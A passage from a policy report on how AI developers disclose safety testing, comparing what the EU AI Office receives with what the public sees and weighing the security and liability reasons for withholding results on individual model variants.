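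Developers also rarely disclose in model cards which other models supplied training examples or feedback. Someone using a distilled model cannot tell whether its refusals came from a well-tested teacher, or look up that teacher's known weaknesses. Chae and colleagues propose a standard safety card that would list a model's ancestors, explain the source of its safety training and report how the model behaved in adversarial tests.

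### What regulators can see and the public cannot

Five facts would help an outsider judge a release decision, and developers seldom publish all of them. The EU code requires signatories to give the AI Office most of this information for a model with systemic risk:

| Fact | Does the AI Office receive it? |
|---|---|
| Which variants the developer withheld, and why | Not necessarily, unless the developer uses them |
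| What standard the model had to meet | Yes, with a justification |
| How much time and other resources testers had | Yes |
| How the developer decided to proceed | Yes, including any influence from outside evaluators |
| How results differed between versions | Yes, where this helps explain a systemic risk |

The public receives much less information. A signatory publishes a summary only if this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. The summary only has to describe the results and safeguards at a high level, and the company can remove commercially sensitive details.

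Some developers, including OpenAI and Meta, publish some of this information voluntarily, but not all of it. A reader may learn who approved a model but not what standard they applied, or see a model's test score but not which of its other variants scored worse.

### The case for disclosing more

Open weights make disclosure more useful, because people other than the developer have to make safety decisions about the model. For example, a hospital that runs a 20B variant needs that variant's refusal results, and someone who compresses a model needs the uncompressed model's results for comparison.

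Published results also let readers correct mistakes, such as the apparent one in OctoAI's overall toxicity scores. When rivals publish good tests, other developers can more easily make and check comparisons with public models. Confidential reports to a regulator cannot provide these benefits, and they leave out models below the regulator's threshold, including most of the small variants that people run on their own computers.

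### Reasons for secrecy

Some red-teaming details are dangerous to publish. A list of jailbreaks that still work would help attackers, and a full account of a biological test might reveal which missing step a would-be attacker most needs. The danger lasts longer with open weights because the developer cannot fix existing copies. Meta had a reasonable case for withholding some details of Spark's safeguards.

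Security is a stronger reason for withholding some information than other information. The number of hours spent testing, the name of the committee that approved a release and the fact that nobody tested the 7B variant separately would barely help an attacker. Results by variant are a little more sensitive, since they show which model refuses least, but an attacker with the weights can easily find that out. Wan and colleagues think that companies can describe even their protections against theft of model weights in general terms with little or no harm to security. Anthropic and Google did so, although both had cited security as a reason for withholding other information.

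Lawyers may worry more about liability. Wan and colleagues suggest that reporting a model's risks could make lawsuits more likely, whereas reporting its abilities helps to sell it. A company that publishes a 13% failure rate gives an injured person evidence that it knew about the problem. It might then test less so that it has nothing to disclose. Requiring companies to run certain tests, as well as publish the results, would reduce that temptation.

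Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) explains that SB 53 exempts reports of critical safety incidents from the state's public records law and requires agencies to consider trade secrets and security before sharing them. Companies may report an incident more fully if competitors and claimants cannot request the report. This reasoning supports confidential incident reports more strongly than it supports withholding routine test results from the people who use a model.

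Disclosing poor results can also hurt a company. If Meta had left the 34B model's unfavourable ratings out of the Llama 2 paper, few people would have known there was anything to criticise. A developer that reports a weak result may look worse than a rival that reports nothing, even if the rival's model is more dangerous.

IBM's score of 95 shows that a company can disclose a great deal and stay in business. But IBM sells mainly to other companies, which may value documentation more than the general public does, so its experience does not prove that every developer could disclose as much without harming its business. Common requirements would make a failure to report as noticeable as a bad result. They would also make comparisons fairer, because each developer would have to report the same risks for the same kinds of variant.

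A rule could reasonably require developers to explain why they withheld a variant that they had announced or whose results they had used to promote the model family. Llama 2 34B and WizardLM-2 70B would both qualify. Requiring an explanation for every unreleased model would be excessive, since developers train many experimental versions that they never intend to publish. For each variant covered, the developer could state its reason for withholding the model and give a date for reviewing the decision, without publishing dangerous prompts or trade secrets.
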